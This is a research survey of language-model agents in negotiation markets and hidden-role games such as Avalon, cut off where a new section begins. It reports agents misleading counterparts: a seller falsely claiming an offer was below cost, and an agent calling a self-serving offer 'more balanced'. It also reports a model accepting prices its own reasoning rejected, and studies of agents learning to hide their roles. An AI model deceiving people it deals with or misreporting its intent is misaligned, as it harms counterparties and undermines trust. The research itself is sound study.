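Erdogan and colleagues measure the balance of a deal with the formula 4(v − p)(p − c) ÷ (v − c)², where p is the price, c is the seller's cost and v is the buyer's value. The score is 1 if both sides gain equally, and 0 if one side gets all the gains or there is no deal.

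| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Balance score | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 55 | 60 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 55 | 15 | 45 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Of the 61 whole-number prices from 40 to 100, only 13 give each side at least 40 per cent of the surplus.

In the researchers' version of this game, each agent knows its own cost or value, and both know that costs and values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 20 to 100. On each turn, an agent can propose a price, accept the other's offer or end the talks. The agent sending the final message can only accept or reject, so with a limit of two messages, one agent makes a single offer and the other answers it.

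Hiding a value can shift the price. Suppose an item is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. If the buyer convinces the seller that it is worth only 60 to her, and they split the apparent surplus equally, the price is 50 and she gets 50 of the true surplus of 60. But if the seller also claims that his cost is 80, no price seems to suit both, and they lose the deal unless one of them backs down. Something similar happened in one of the experiments, where a seller run by Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of 22.4 but turned down an offer of 26, claiming it was below cost. The buyer's value was 26.6, so both would have gained.

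### What private values make impossible

Agents can also miss good deals when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the seller with a cost of 40 can make only one offer and knows only that the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 20 and 100. The buyer accepts a price p with probability (100 − p)/80, so the seller's expected gain is (p − 40)(100 − p)/80, which is highest at p = 70. A buyer with a value of 60 refuses this price, although both would gain from a trade at 50. At a price of 70, half of the trades that could benefit both agents don't happen.

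Different rules can reduce this loss but can't remove it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side's value is private and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. This assumes that both sides take part voluntarily, each acts in its own interest, and nobody outside the deal subsidises it. When values are evenly spread, the best rules allow a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least a quarter of the range, which is 20 for values from 20 to 100. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades then fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost.

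So a score below 100 per cent doesn't always mean poor bargaining. The limit doesn't apply when both sides know all the values, because they can see which prices would suit them both.

The theorem also assumes that agents respond to incentives, and language models don't always. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a type of auction in which bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did this in all 30 trials. The other usually bid close to the item's value to it, but bid the exact value in only 3.3 per cent of trials.

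### Changing who knows what

Erdogan and colleagues gave agents three levels of information in three kinds of market:

| | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining over one item** | Own cost or value | Also whether a profitable price exists | Both exact values |
| **Trading several resources** | Own values | Also how the other agent ranks the resources | Both agents' exact values |
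| **Auction with three buyers and three sellers** | Own cost or value | Also the ranking of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost | Everyone's exact values |

The experiments covered ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, mostly with copies of the same model on every side. Each agent was told to maximise its own gain.

A safeguard blocked any bargain that would have left one side worse off than no deal. Claude Sonnet 5 needed it 13 times in the 180 negotiations with least or coarse information. In 11 of these cases, the model accepted a losing price even though it had recommended rejecting it in its written reasoning. It never did this with full information.

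#### More deals, less equal ones

If the seller in the earlier example knew that the buyer's value was 100, his best single offer would be just under 100. The buyer would accept, and the seller would get nearly the whole surplus. The agents came close to this. With a limit of two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first took 69 per cent of the surplus with coarse information and 97 per cent with full information. When the buyer moved first, full information reduced the seller's share from 27 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

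With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 per cent but lowered the average balance score of its agreements from 0.84 (the score for a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (the score for a split of about 94–6).

Other models did better when they had longer to talk. With six messages, full information improved the overall score, which counts failed negotiations as 0, for seven of the ten models. Grok 4.7 was one of the exceptions. Its agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent, but the average balance score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

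#### Smaller gains from trade

Unlike in bargaining over one item, an unequal price in the resource market can reduce the total gain. Suppose agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one unit of X and two of Y. A values each X at 5 and each Y at 95, while B values each X at 55 and each Y at 45. If they swap both of A's Xs for both of B's Ys, A gains 180 and B gains 20. If B gives only one Y for the two Xs, A gains 85 and B gains 65. The second deal is better for B, but the total gain falls from 200 to 150. If B knows A's exact values, it can tell that A would still profit from the second deal.

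Some models used exact values to gain at another agent's expense. When GPT-6 Sol agents had full instead of coarse information, their total gains fell from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum. In markets where agent B had more opportunity to use exact values this way, its gain rose by 11 percentage points and agent A's fell by 22.5. For Claude Sonnet 5 agents, full information raised the total from 72 to 86 per cent because they found better trades.

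The auctions had the largest losses. Everyone submitted one price at the same time, and a pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price. With full information, the seller in the earlier example might ask for 90 while the buyer bids 50, each hoping for most of the surplus, and neither gets any. Total gains fell for nine of the ten models, from 95 to 64 per cent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97 to 62 per cent for Grok 4.7. The bids and asking prices nearly always matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyer often bid less than the seller asked, so they didn't trade.

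These losses can't come from the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found, because nothing was hidden. The agents seem to have used what they knew to demand more. In another test, a third copy of the model proposed the trade and aimed for the highest total gain. With everyone's exact values, it achieved nearly the maximum total gain. Exact values also helped most models when there were ten resources to trade, probably because good trades were harder to find.

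The size of these effects is uncertain because each bargaining average covers only 30 negotiations, and the error bars reflect differences between markets, not how much a model's behaviour varies when it repeats the same market.

### Many agreements, few good ones

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticPay, a benchmark in which agents negotiate online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals. They agree on a price along with terms such as delivery speed or lease length. Each agent has private weights for how much each term matters to it. Some of the 160 tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each.

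The extra terms can increase the surplus. If faster delivery is worth 8 to the buyer and costs the seller 3, including it adds 5 to their joint gains, and the price determines who gets them. The researchers divide each side's gain by the largest joint gain possible, so an efficient and equal contract gives each side 0.5. This table shows the results, counting failed and loss-making deals as 0 in the two middle columns:

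| Model | Timed out | Joint gain (at most 1) | Smaller of the two gains (at most 0.5) | Overall score (at most 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 0.54 | 0.15 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 0.41 | 0.12 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 0.43 | 0.13 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 0.35 | 0.08 | 25.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.09 | 22.9 |

The overall score also rewards agents for reaching a deal and for doing so quickly.

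Few negotiations ran out of time, but agreements captured on average only 57 to 67 per cent of the possible joint gain, depending on the model. InternVL3-38B averaged 57 per cent among agreements but only 29 per cent across all tasks. Timeouts are too rare to explain this difference, which suggests that many of its contracts left one side worse off than no deal.

No model's agreements were both efficient and fair more than 8.9 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues counted a contract as efficient if its joint gain was within 0.05 of the maximum, and as fair if the product of the two gains was at least 0.20. This fairness standard is lenient, since an efficient contract can pass even if one side gets 72 per cent of the joint gain. Of Claude's agreements, 21.2 per cent were efficient and 8.5 per cent were both efficient and fair. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5 and 8.1 per cent. Claude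 found efficient contracts more often, but a larger share of them were unfair.

Private information probably causes some of this inefficiency. The agents may also be missing deals that they know enough to find.

### Does knowing more help the informed side?

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's preferences. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition with the model Qwen3-235B. They scored each agent's outcome from 0, as good for the agent as walking away, to 1, its ideal contract.

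| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The buyer scored higher on average when the seller was given information, but the scores appear to cover only completed deals, and more negotiations failed when the seller was informed. If we count a failure as 0 for both sides, informing the seller barely changes the buyer's average, from 0.57 to 0.56, and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate barely changed, and the buyer's average rose from 0.57 to 0.64 on the same calculation. The information did not help the seller in that experiment either.

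The models' written reasoning shows that informed agents usually understood what the other side wanted. Sellers used this knowledge mainly to accommodate the buyer. When the two wanted different versions of the car, interior, warranty or service package, the deal included the buyer's choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave in on the car model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. Requiring both agents to plan what to ask for before each concession didn't make the deals more efficient.

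The instructions may have contributed. The researchers told both agents that reaching a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth taking. With Qwen, however, buyers conceded less despite the same advice.

In simpler markets, information did help the side that had it. Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values to the seller alone. With two messages and the seller moving first, sellers played by all ten models gained more than when both sides had coarse information. When the buyer moved first, the seller could only accept or reject, and as expected, the extra information did not help sellers played by nine models. In auctions, the informed side also got a larger share with all four models tested.

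The task may explain the difference. A seller who knows the buyer's value has only a single number to use, whereas Cosentino's sellers had to turn a ranked list into a series of trades across ten terms. The car negotiations also used older models, so we can't be sure whether the task or the models mattered more.

#### An informed buyer and an uninformed seller

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment for a product, and only the buyer ever knew the demand for it. In 9,840 negotiations between nine models, the agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus before any cost of delay. These agents had only two terms to settle, and the researchers gave them the payoff formulas and the odds. The result suggests that private information alone needn't cause losses as large as those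 in AgenticPay.

However, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. When the researchers counted later deals as worth less, the agents lost 21 to 34 per cent of the possible surplus to this delay. The weakest group of models also accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

The experiment had no uninformed buyer for comparison, so it can't show how much the information was worth. The buyer's share varied widely even though the buyer always had the advantage. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu told each agent how patient to be, and they report that this explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that their design produced.

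### A shared resource without a stated reward

In all these markets, agents know their own payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues removed this knowledge too in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026. Their simulation resembles the GovSim fishery, but the agents are not told how their actions lead to payoffs. By contrast, agents given a noisy reading of a shared reward still had a reward signal to learn from.

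The agents share a resource that grows back fastest when it is half full. With a capacity of 100 and a growth rate of 0.4, a stock of 50 grows by 10 per round, while a stock of 10 grows by only 3.6. An agent takes more of the resource when it puts more effort into harvesting. Each agent must consume a fixed amount per round, and it starves if its savings run out.

Several things take the place of the missing reward description:

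- **Experience.** Each agent sees the current stock and the recent results of its own actions.
- **Other agents.** It also sees what a few randomly chosen agents did and how they fared, so it can imitate the successful ones.
- **Punishment.** An agent can pay a cost to reduce another's savings.
- **A voted norm.** Each agent proposes a rule in plain language, and the group votes on the proposals. The program announces the winning rule to everyone before the next round.

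The program doesn't enforce the rule. The agents decide for themselves who has broken it and whether to punish them.

Gupta and colleagues first used simple programmed agents to check that the simulation reproduced known findings about people, such as that cooperation declines without punishment. They then compared language models in rich and poor environments, with either altruistic or selfish starting strategies. They report that punishment and social learning could produce cooperation with different models, but the models differed systematically in how well they sustained it and formed norms.

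These results concern cooperation more than fairness. One of the two main measures is how long the society lasts before the resource runs low or the first agent starves. This somewhat resembles maximin, because a group can't score well by letting one member starve. The other measure compares the total harvest with the largest sustainable one. Neither shows how evenly the survivors divided the harvest.

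The researchers hid the rewards partly because a model given them may repeat a strategy from its training data instead of working one out. Their design makes this harder, but a model trained on text about overfishing could still infer that restraint brings higher rewards, especially since it is shown the stock.

### Fairness, haggling or politeness

Erdogan and colleagues told their bargaining agents to maximise their own payoff, with no extra reward for fairness. Some agents still shared, so we need an explanation other than fairness, even for equal splits.

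With a limit of two, four or six messages, the agent that starts also makes the last offer, and the other must take it or get nothing. Theory predicts that if both agents are selfish and know all the values, the one that starts will get nearly everything, however long they talk. This is roughly what happened with two messages, where the average balance score of agreements under full information was 0.24 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.06 for GPT-6 Sol. But with six messages, the scores rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

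If these models cared about fairness, we would expect them to share even when only one offer is allowed. It seems more likely that longer talks led them to trade concessions until they met near the middle, without working out which side had the final move. Their words aren't reliable evidence of fairness either. In the resource market, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it would have raised the agent's own share from 27 to 93 per cent.

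Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned, could also produce equal splits. In 123 of Cosentino's negotiations, all for the same type of car, the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. If a seller opens at 100 and a buyer at 40, and they concede at the same rate, they will agree on 70 whatever they think of fairness. This evidence is only a correlation, but an experimenter could test for anchoring by choosing the opening price at random.

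Politeness is another possibility. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training on human feedback may make models concede too early, because people tend to prefer agreeable answers. If so, we might expect agents to bargain harder when they can't talk. But when Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 per cent for GPT-5-mini, while Google's stronger models shifted in favour of the seller. Conversation affected the division, but politeness alone would not explain these opposite shifts.

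Some researchers instruct agents to show restraint. AgenticPay, for example, tells sellers to maximise profit "while being reasonable", so a generous seller may just be following instructions. A better test of fairness would let an agent make a single offer with full information and no instructions about what to maximise.

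## Equilibria and trained players in games with secret teams

Players in Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon know what each team wants but have to work out who belongs to which team, whereas agents in a bargain know who they are dealing with but have to guess what the other side wants.

### How the games work

In all these games, the uninformed majority must rely on public talk, votes and the visible results of hidden actions. In Mafia, also called Werewolf, the minority secretly eliminates a villager each night. Each day, all the survivors, including the mafiosi, vote to eliminate a suspect. The game ends when one team is gone.

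In Avalon, nobody leaves the game, and the hidden act is sabotage. With five players, three are loyal and two are spies. Each of up to five rounds works as follows:

1. A leader proposes two or three players for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal in public. If a majority rejects it, the next player proposes a team.
2. Each player on the mission secretly chooses success or sabotage. Loyal players must choose success, and one sabotage is enough to make the mission fail.
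3. Everyone learns how many players sabotaged the mission, but not which ones.

The loyal team wins by completing three missions, and the spies win if three missions fail. In the usual version, one loyal player, Merlin, knows who the spies are. The spies can still win after three successful missions by guessing who Merlin is, so Merlin has to help without attracting attention.

Unlike in a social dilemma, a loyal player never gains by acting against its team's interests, because all members of a team win or lose together. But loyal players can't tell whom to cooperate with. Carminati and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in a computer network when an attacker secretly controls some of its nodes.

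### What one sabotage reveals

Suppose players A to E play without Merlin, and C is loyal. Two of the other four are spies, so C sees six possible pairs: AB, AD, AE, BD, BE and DE. Each of the four appears in three of these pairs, so each has a one in two chance of being a spy.

A and B go on a mission, and exactly one sabotage turns up. If spies always sabotage, the spies can't be A and B, who would have produced two sabotages, or D and E, who would have produced none. That leaves AD, AE, BD and BE, so one spy is A or B and the other is D or E. But each of these four players appears in two of the four remaining pairs, so each still has a one-half probability of being a spy.

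C has still learned something useful about combinations of players. A three-person mission of A, B and C is now certain to include a spy. A mission of A, C and D now has a one in four chance of being free of spies, up from one in six. A player who kept a separate suspicion score for each of the others would miss this.

Spies can also hold back. Suppose each spy on a mission sabotages with probability s, independently of the other. The probability of exactly one sabotage is then s if one of A and B is a spy, 2s(1 − s) if both are, and 0 if neither is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that both are spies after one sabotage is (1 − s)/(3 − s). The table compares spies who always sabotage with spies who do so half the time:

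| C's estimate | Before the mission | One sabotage, s = 1 | One sabotage, s = ½ | No sabotage, s = 1 | No sabotage, s = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both spies | 17% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| Exactly one of them is | 67% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 62% |
| Neither is | 17% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 31% |
| A is a spy | 50% | 50% | 60% | 0% | 38% |

If spies always sabotage, a mission without sabotage proves that A and B are loyal. If spies sabotage only half the time, the chance that both are loyal after such a mission is 31 per cent. A sabotage still proves that at least one of A and B is a spy, because loyal players can't sabotage. C's other conclusions depend on a guess about how the spies play.

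Programs that infer roles often treat public events separately from what players say. *CSP4SDG* (2025) uses events such as votes and mission results as hard constraints on who could hold which role, and players' statements as soft constraints.

### An equilibrium for players who don't know their allies

How often spies should hold back depends on how the loyal players respond, and the loyal players' best response depends on what the spies do. Game theorists normally look for an equilibrium in such cases, but Carminati and colleagues argue that the usual kinds of equilibrium don't suit these games.

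The ordinary type of equilibrium, called a Nash equilibrium, is too weak for a team. If three allies all vote for a bad plan, none of them can change the result alone, so their votes form an equilibrium even though they would all gain by switching together.

Theories of team games often assume that teammates can coordinate in private before play begins. In a secret-team game, the teams don't exist yet at that point. If the loyal players could share a password that the spies lacked, they could all announce it at the start and expose the spies.

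Carminati and colleagues split each player into two halves, one that moves if the player is dealt a loyal role and one that moves if the player is dealt a spy role. The other players see only the player's name, so they can't tell which half is acting. The loyal halves form one team and the spy halves form the other, so the teams are fixed. In a *hidden-role equilibrium*, the loyal team commits to the joint strategy that does best against spies who know it and respond as well as they can. The *value* of the game is the loyal team's expected result, which in Avalon is its chance of winning.

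It matters which side commits to a strategy first in these games, unlike in an ordinary two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the spies had to commit first, the loyal players could pick a long random password that the spies' strategy didn't account for. With private channels, the value of the game would then be the same as if the teams were public. The loyal team therefore has to commit first, which makes the concept rather pessimistic, since real spies seldom know their opponents' whole strategy.

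### What private communication makes possible

The loyal team's chances also depend on how players can communicate. Carminati and colleagues compare games with no communication, games with only public messages, and games with both public messages and private channels between each pair of players. Other players can see that a private message was sent, but they can't read it.

One of their examples shows the difference. Five players, one of them secretly an adversary, choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the loyal players win only if all five choices match. Without communication, the best the loyal players can do is choose at random, which wins one time in 16. Public messages don't help, because the adversary can pretend to be loyal, listen, and then choose the number the others are less likely to pick.

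With private channels, the loyal players can win one time in six. Imagine a trusted mediator who privately recommends a number to each player. The mediator picks at random from twelve lists: all 0s, all 1s, and the ten lists in which one player's number differs from the rest. An adversary who receives a 0 faces six equally likely cases:

- In four cases, one of the loyal players has the odd number, so the loyal team has already lost.
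- In one case, everyone else also has a 0, and the adversary wins by playing 1.
- In one case, everyone else has a 1, and the adversary wins by playing 0.

The adversary can't tell the last two cases apart, so whatever it plays, the loyal team wins in one of them.

The real game has no mediator, but the players can imitate one with *secure multi-party computation*, a set of cryptographic methods that let a group compute a joint result without anyone revealing their own input. The method Carminati and colleagues use works as long as more than half the players follow the protocol.

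The mediator also makes it easier to calculate the value, because the game reduces to a contest between two players, the mediator and a single adversary who controls all the spies. The table shows how hard the calculation is when the number of players is fixed and the spies are a minority:

| | No communication | Public messages | Private channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spies act as one player** | NP-complete | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
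| **Spies act separately** | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | coNP-hard |

Polynomial time means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. No known algorithm solves the problems in the other cells that fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. With public messages only, it isn't even clear that any algorithm can find the value in finite time. This gap is awkward because people usually play these games by talking in front of everyone.

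### What Avalon is worth to the loyal team

Avalon with five or six players falls into the tractable case. The spies know each other's roles, and Carminati and colleagues prove that they would gain nothing from being controlled by a single player. The full game has at least 10⁵⁶ information sets, which are situations that a player can tell apart. After simplifications that leave the value unchanged, the researchers could solve it exactly:

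| Special roles | Five players: loyal team completes three missions | Five players: spies then guess Merlin | Value, five players | Value, six players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | – | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin, one Mordred | 0.669 | 0.387 | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 0.905 | 0.383 | 0.558 | not solved |

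Mordred is a spy whom Merlin can't see. Percival is a loyal player who sees Merlin and the spy Morgana, but doesn't know which is which.

The value of 0.3 without special roles can be derived by counting teams. Two of the five missions need two players, and the other three need three. Carminati and colleagues show that the value stays the same if the two small missions succeed automatically. The loyal team then needs one more success, and a three-person mission is safe only if it consists of the three loyal players. There are ten possible trios and three attempts, which gives 3/10. So against spies who play well, loyal players can do no better than guess a different trio each time. In the earlier example, C would have learned nothing from the mission of A and B, because the spies would have let it succeed.

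When the game includes Merlin, the loyal team always completes its missions. Merlin privately reports the spies' names to the mediator. Both spies can also claim to be Merlin, but the three large missions are enough to test the resulting claims, of which there are at most three. The spies then have to guess which of the three loyal players is Merlin.

When both spies are Mordreds, Merlin does not know who they are, but giving one loyal player a distinct role card still helps the group. If only one player claims to be Merlin, the group knows that this player is loyal. That leaves six trios that could be the loyal team, and three attempts find the right one half the time.

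The loyal team would always win Avalon if the teams were public. Secrecy makes it lose between 25 and about 72 per cent of games, depending on the roles and the number of players. In any game that the majority would be sure to win with public teams, its chance of winning with secret teams is at least one divided by the number of possible spy teams, which is one in ten with five players and two spies.

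These values apply to players who have private channels and can run cryptographic protocols. Carminati and colleagues expect that people would be unable to understand most of the equilibrium strategies. The values are therefore a reference point for perfect play and don't predict results for people around a table or agents that can't send messages.

### DeepRole

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, an earlier program that had to play Avalon without any messages. DeepRole plays the five-player version with Merlin and combines three methods.

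**Counterfactual regret minimisation** repeatedly simulates play and calculates how much better each action would have done than the program's current strategy. Suppose the program approves a proposed mission half the time, and approving would win 60 per cent of games while rejecting would win 50. Its current strategy wins 55 per cent on average, so its regret for not approving grows by 5 points, and it approves more often in the next simulation. This process leads towards a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it may not do so with more players.

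**Deduction.** There are 60 ways to deal the roles to five players. DeepRole gives each deal a probability based on how likely the players' moves would be under that deal. But it calculates this likelihood separately for each player, so it can give impossible deals some probability. For example, if A and B's mission fails, at least one of them must be a spy, but the separate calculations still allow both to be loyal. DeepRole therefore uses an extra step to set the probability of such deals to zero.

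**Learned values.** The game is too big to simulate to the end at every move, so DeepRole stops early and evaluates the position with one of 45 neural networks, each for a different stage of the game. The network takes the current probabilities of all 60 deals and estimates the loyal team's chance of winning under each deal. Serrino and colleagues trained the networks from the end of the game backwards, using simulated positions and no human games.

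DeepRole did better than the other programs tested. When a fifth player joined a group with at least two DeepRole agents, it always won more often if it was also DeepRole than if it was any of the alternatives. The weakest DeepRole variant had no deduction and a simpler network.

#### Playing with people

The researchers then had DeepRole play on a website for Avalon enthusiasts. People could chat, but DeepRole neither wrote messages nor read them. Everyone knew which players were programs. The table shows how often the added player's team won, in per cent, with standard errors:

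| | DeepRole joins four DeepRoles | Person joins four DeepRoles | DeepRole joins four people | Person joins four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 46.9 ± 0.6 | 38.8 ± 1.3 | 60.0 ± 5.5 | 48.1 ± 1.2 |
| As a loyal player | 34.4 ± 0.7 | 25.6 ± 1.5 | 51.4 ± 8.2 | 40.3 ± 1.5 |
| As a spy | 65.6 ± 0.9 | 57.8 ± 2.0 | 67.4 ± 7.1 | 59.7 ± 1.9 |

Serrino and colleagues conclude that DeepRole outperformed people as both a teammate and an opponent. The evidence is strong for games with four DeepRoles, where the comparison with people uses 1,451 games. It is much weaker for games with four people, because DeepRole played only 80 of them. It was a spy in 43 of these (54 per cent), compared with an expected 40 per cent under a random deal, and this raised its overall score because spies win more often. If we weight the roles as a random deal would, DeepRole's win rate falls from 60.0 to 57.8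 per cent. The remaining lead of about 10 points is 1.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Even so, the program's performance is impressive. It was trained without human data and played silently, yet it did at least about as well as experienced players who could talk. When it played as a loyal member with four people, it usually identified the spies in games where three missions succeeded.

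Five copies of DeepRole won only 34.4 per cent of games as the loyal team, whereas Carminati and colleagues calculated a value of 66.7 per cent for the same roles. The lack of private channels probably explains much of this gap, though DeepRole may also play worse than the best possible silent strategy.

### Hidden Agenda

In Avalon, players choose from a short list of moves. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) puts secret teams into a two-dimensional world where agents also have to judge one another by how they move. Four crewmates try to refuel their spaceship, and one impostor tries to stop them. The impostor knows everyone's role, while each crewmate knows only its own.

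The game alternates between two phases. In the *situation phase*, agents collect fuel cells from the corner rooms and drop them into a grate in the middle. Each agent sees only a small area around itself. The impostor can fire a short-range beam that freezes a crewmate for the rest of the game. The *voting phase* begins when another crewmate sees the impostor fire, or after 200 time steps. For 25 steps, agents can vote against someone or abstain, and they can change their votes as they see how the others are voting. An agent that receives at least half the final votes goes to jail for the rest of the game.

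The crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the impostor. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active. Each winner gets 4 points and each loser loses 4. Smaller rewards during the game encourage crewmates to carry fuel and the impostor to freeze crewmates.

#### Three ways for training to end

Kopparapu and colleagues first trained agents with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In all ten runs, the impostor ended up winning by freezing crewmates. To help the algorithm, the researchers then gave the part of the network that estimates future reward everyone's role and distance during training, and also trained the network to predict the roles. The agents didn't have the extra information when they played.

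Of ten runs with this method, three ended with the crewmates winning mostly by voting, two with them winning mostly by delivering fuel, and five with the impostor winning by freezing crewmates. In the runs the crewmates won, role predictions improved early. The researchers think that once one team wins quickly enough, the other gets too little feedback to learn a counter-strategy.

The researchers call these outcomes equilibria but note that they aren't Nash equilibria. Learning tends to settle on them, even though a losing team might well have a better strategy that it hasn't found. The researchers also chose the game's settings to produce a wide variety of strategies, so the 3–2–5 split is weak evidence about secret-team games in general.

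In the runs where crewmates won by delivering fuel, they tended to work in pairs, and partners often voted alike. People use a similar strategy in *Among Us*, the video game that partly inspired Hidden Agenda, where a partner can protect a player or report an attack. But these agents had always trained with the same four others, and the same agent had always been the impostor, so they may have learned that agent's habits instead of a general way to spot impostors.

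### Learning to influence what others believe

DeepRole and Hidden Agenda are early systems. Many later studies use language models, which can take part in the players' discussions, as in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026). Work on trained agents has also continued with *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of environments for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, which includes Hidden Agenda. Some researchers have shifted their focus from how agents infer other players' roles to how agents influence what other players believe about theirs.

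Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an agent is a spy. The agent then does something that spies do 90 per cent of the time and loyal players do 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the observer's estimate should rise to 67 per cent. An agent that can predict this rise can take it into account when choosing an action. One earlier method rewarded agents directly for actions that hid their role.

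*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) removes the reward for deception. Its agents learn how much reward tends to follow each combination of beliefs among the other players, then favour actions that should lead to beliefs that bring high reward a few steps later. Depending on the game, this can mean hiding a role or revealing it. In Avalon, an agent may want to reveal its role to allies while hiding it from enemies.

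In their version of Avalon, agents trained without this influence won 34 per cent of games, and agents rewarded for hiding their role won 24 per cent. The new method won 42 per cent when it assumed all observers had the same view, and 56 per cent when it modelled each observer separately. Only the 56 per cent result is clearly better than no influence, because the standard error on the 42 per cent is about 9 points. In Rescue-the-General, a game with larger maps and six players, the best version won 21 per cent of games compared with 10 per cent, but the uncertainty was larger than the difference.

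The agents played only against opponents they had trained with, so these results don't show whether the method would work against new opponents. The results do suggest that a fixed preference for deception isn't necessarily an advantage, even in games built around hidden roles.

### Why a win rate is not a fairness score

Secret-team games measure how well allies cooperate when they can't identify one another. Loyal players have to pool what they know, agree on whom to trust and avoid helping their enemies, without a reliable way to tell whether they are talking to an ally or a spy. The spies' results also measure cooperation, since spies have to protect each other without making their connection obvious.

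Even as a measure of cooperation, a win rate needs context. In five-player Avalon, perfect loyal play with private channels wins 28 to 67 per cent of games, depending only on the special roles. A player can also win more often without cooperating any better. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained each role separately, and only the Assassin, the spy who makes the final guess, clearly improved, by getting better at identifying Merlin.

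Win rates are even less useful for measuring fairness. Teammates get the same result, so they usually have nothing to divide among themselves. If both teams win half the time, the designer has balanced the game well, but we can't infer from this how the agents treat one another.

Fairness matters when a group decides whom to accuse. In the first example, where spies always sabotage, A, B, D and E are equally likely to be spies after the single sabotage. A group that accused one of them at random would be right half the time, and so would a group that always accused the one with the purple avatar, as long as colour was unrelated to role. But in the second group, purple players would bear all the false accusations.

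A researcher could test for this by comparing accusations with the evidence available at the time. Players with the same probability of guilt should face accusations about equally often, whatever their colour, name or place at the table. Reporting how often the group punishes innocent players would also help. In one Hidden Agenda game, the impostor tried to freeze the pink crewmate and missed. The others couldn't tell which of the two had fired and jailed the crewmate. They caught the impostor in the next vote, so the game counts as a win for the crew.

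Players can also treat an accusation itself as evidence. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a game modelled on Among Us. In that game, naming a player made others more likely to vote against that player, and crewmates sometimes lied. Training that included discussion doubled the crew's win rate compared with reinforcement learning alone, but win rate doesn't measure how many innocent players the crew voted out.

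Rewards that differ within a team can also raise a question of fairness. Crewmates in Hidden Agenda earn 0.25 points for each fuel cell they pick up and another 0.25 for delivering it. A wrongly jailed crewmate can't earn more of these points, even if its team wins. The Gini coefficient of the crewmates' individual rewards would capture part of this loss, but the average reward per crewmate, which Kopparapu and colleagues tracked, does not.

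## Language-model agents in games with secret teams

DeepRole played Avalon without talking, but language-model agents play largely by talking, so researchers can study what they say as well as how they vote. The results then depend on how a program turns the game's rules into text.

### How a model takes part

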